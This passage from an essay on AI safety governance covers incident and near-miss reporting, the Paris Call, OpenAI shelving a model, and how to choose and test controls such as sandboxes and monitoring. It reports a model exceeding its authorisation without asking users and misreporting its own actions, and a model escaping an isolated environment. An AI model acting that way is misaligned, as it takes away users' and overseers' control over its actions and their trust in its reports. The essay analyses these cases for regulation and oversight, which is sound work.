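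Developers have written these duties into their own procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

None of these rules requires the broad reporting of near misses that other dangerous industries rely on. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI. Coglianese and Crum suggest moving towards a compulsory central register, and point to US aviation, where people can anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots. Anonymity or limited immunity would also matter for AI, because companies that had disclosed weak accounting controls often fared worse after a restatement than companies that had not.

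On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, since a fault in one company's model may well exist in another's. But without figures for how much the models are used, the alerts won't show the rate of such incidents.

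### A release decision based on behaviour

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its own actions properly. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

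This decision depended on what the tests found, so a control checklist could not have produced it. An assessor who asked whether OpenAI tests its models for deception before release would have written "yes" whether the company shelved the model or launched it.

The case also shows why a performance standard needs more than one measure. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the tension between keeping a model "within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on its predecessor in some areas, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent. If a regulator limited only unauthorised actions, a developer could comply with a model that gives up at the first obstacle. Users might then switch to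 a less cautious model, and the standard would achieve little.

OpenAI's test results were still proxies for harm to customers, since they measured only how the model behaved in evaluations. The company will never learn how much harm the model would have done. Every strict release rule has this drawback, because a shelved model produces no record of use to check the decision against. OpenAI could learn more from models that pass narrowly. If these cause more incidents per million tasks than models that pass easily, the tests are measuring something related to harm in use.

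Outsiders also had no say. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, told reporters that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. A company that sets its own cutoff can change it when a competitor launches something better. To rely on such decisions, a customer or regulator would want the company to publish its tests and cutoffs before it knows the scores.

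### Using incidents to choose controls

Controls and outcomes each make up for a weakness in the other. Controls can act before a catastrophe but may be useless, while incidents show what is useless but may come too late. A sensible design starts with a short list of controls and states, for each one, which failure it should prevent and what evidence would count against it:

| Control | Reason to keep it | Reason to change or drop it |
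|---|---|---|
| Closed test environment | Staged escape attempts fail | A model gets out |
| Live monitoring that can stop a model | It stops staged violations in time | Outsiders keep discovering incidents first |
| Evaluation before release | Scores predict incidents in use | Models with good and bad scores cause equally many |
| Training course on responsible use | Teams that take it have fewer incidents | Similar teams without it do just as well |

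After an incident, investigators would ask which control should have stopped it. If staff skipped the control, the organisation needs to make it easier to follow or harder to skip. If they carried it out as described and it still failed, its design is wrong. The organisation should add a new control only if nothing on the checklist was meant to prevent that failure.

OpenAI changed its controls in this way after the break-in at Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the incident showed that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own. By November, the company was monitoring models across most uses, including every internal use that involved tools. Showing that isolation with monitoring is sufficient will take much more experience than the single escape that showed isolation alone was not.

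An organisation with many similar, low-risk AI systems can test whether a control that never catches anything is worth keeping by removing it from half of them at random. It would need about 200 systems in each half to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of systems that have a near miss each year. Smaller organisations could pool their results, which is another argument for a central register.

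Nobody should run that experiment on a control that guards against mass deaths. Assessors can test such a control with staged failures instead. If it catches 60 out of 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of failures of the kind staged, and it should stay on the list even if it has never caught a real one. If it misses several, the organisation should replace it, even if its record looks good.

A regulator could also adjust its demands to each developer's history. Coglianese and Crum suggest more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure or even official approval of a developer's plans if its technology has already caused trouble. To avoid punishing honesty, the regulator would have to give less weight to incidents that a developer found and reported itself than to those revealed by journalists or victims. Incidents revealed by others should count for more because they show that the developer's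 monitoring failed as well as its model.
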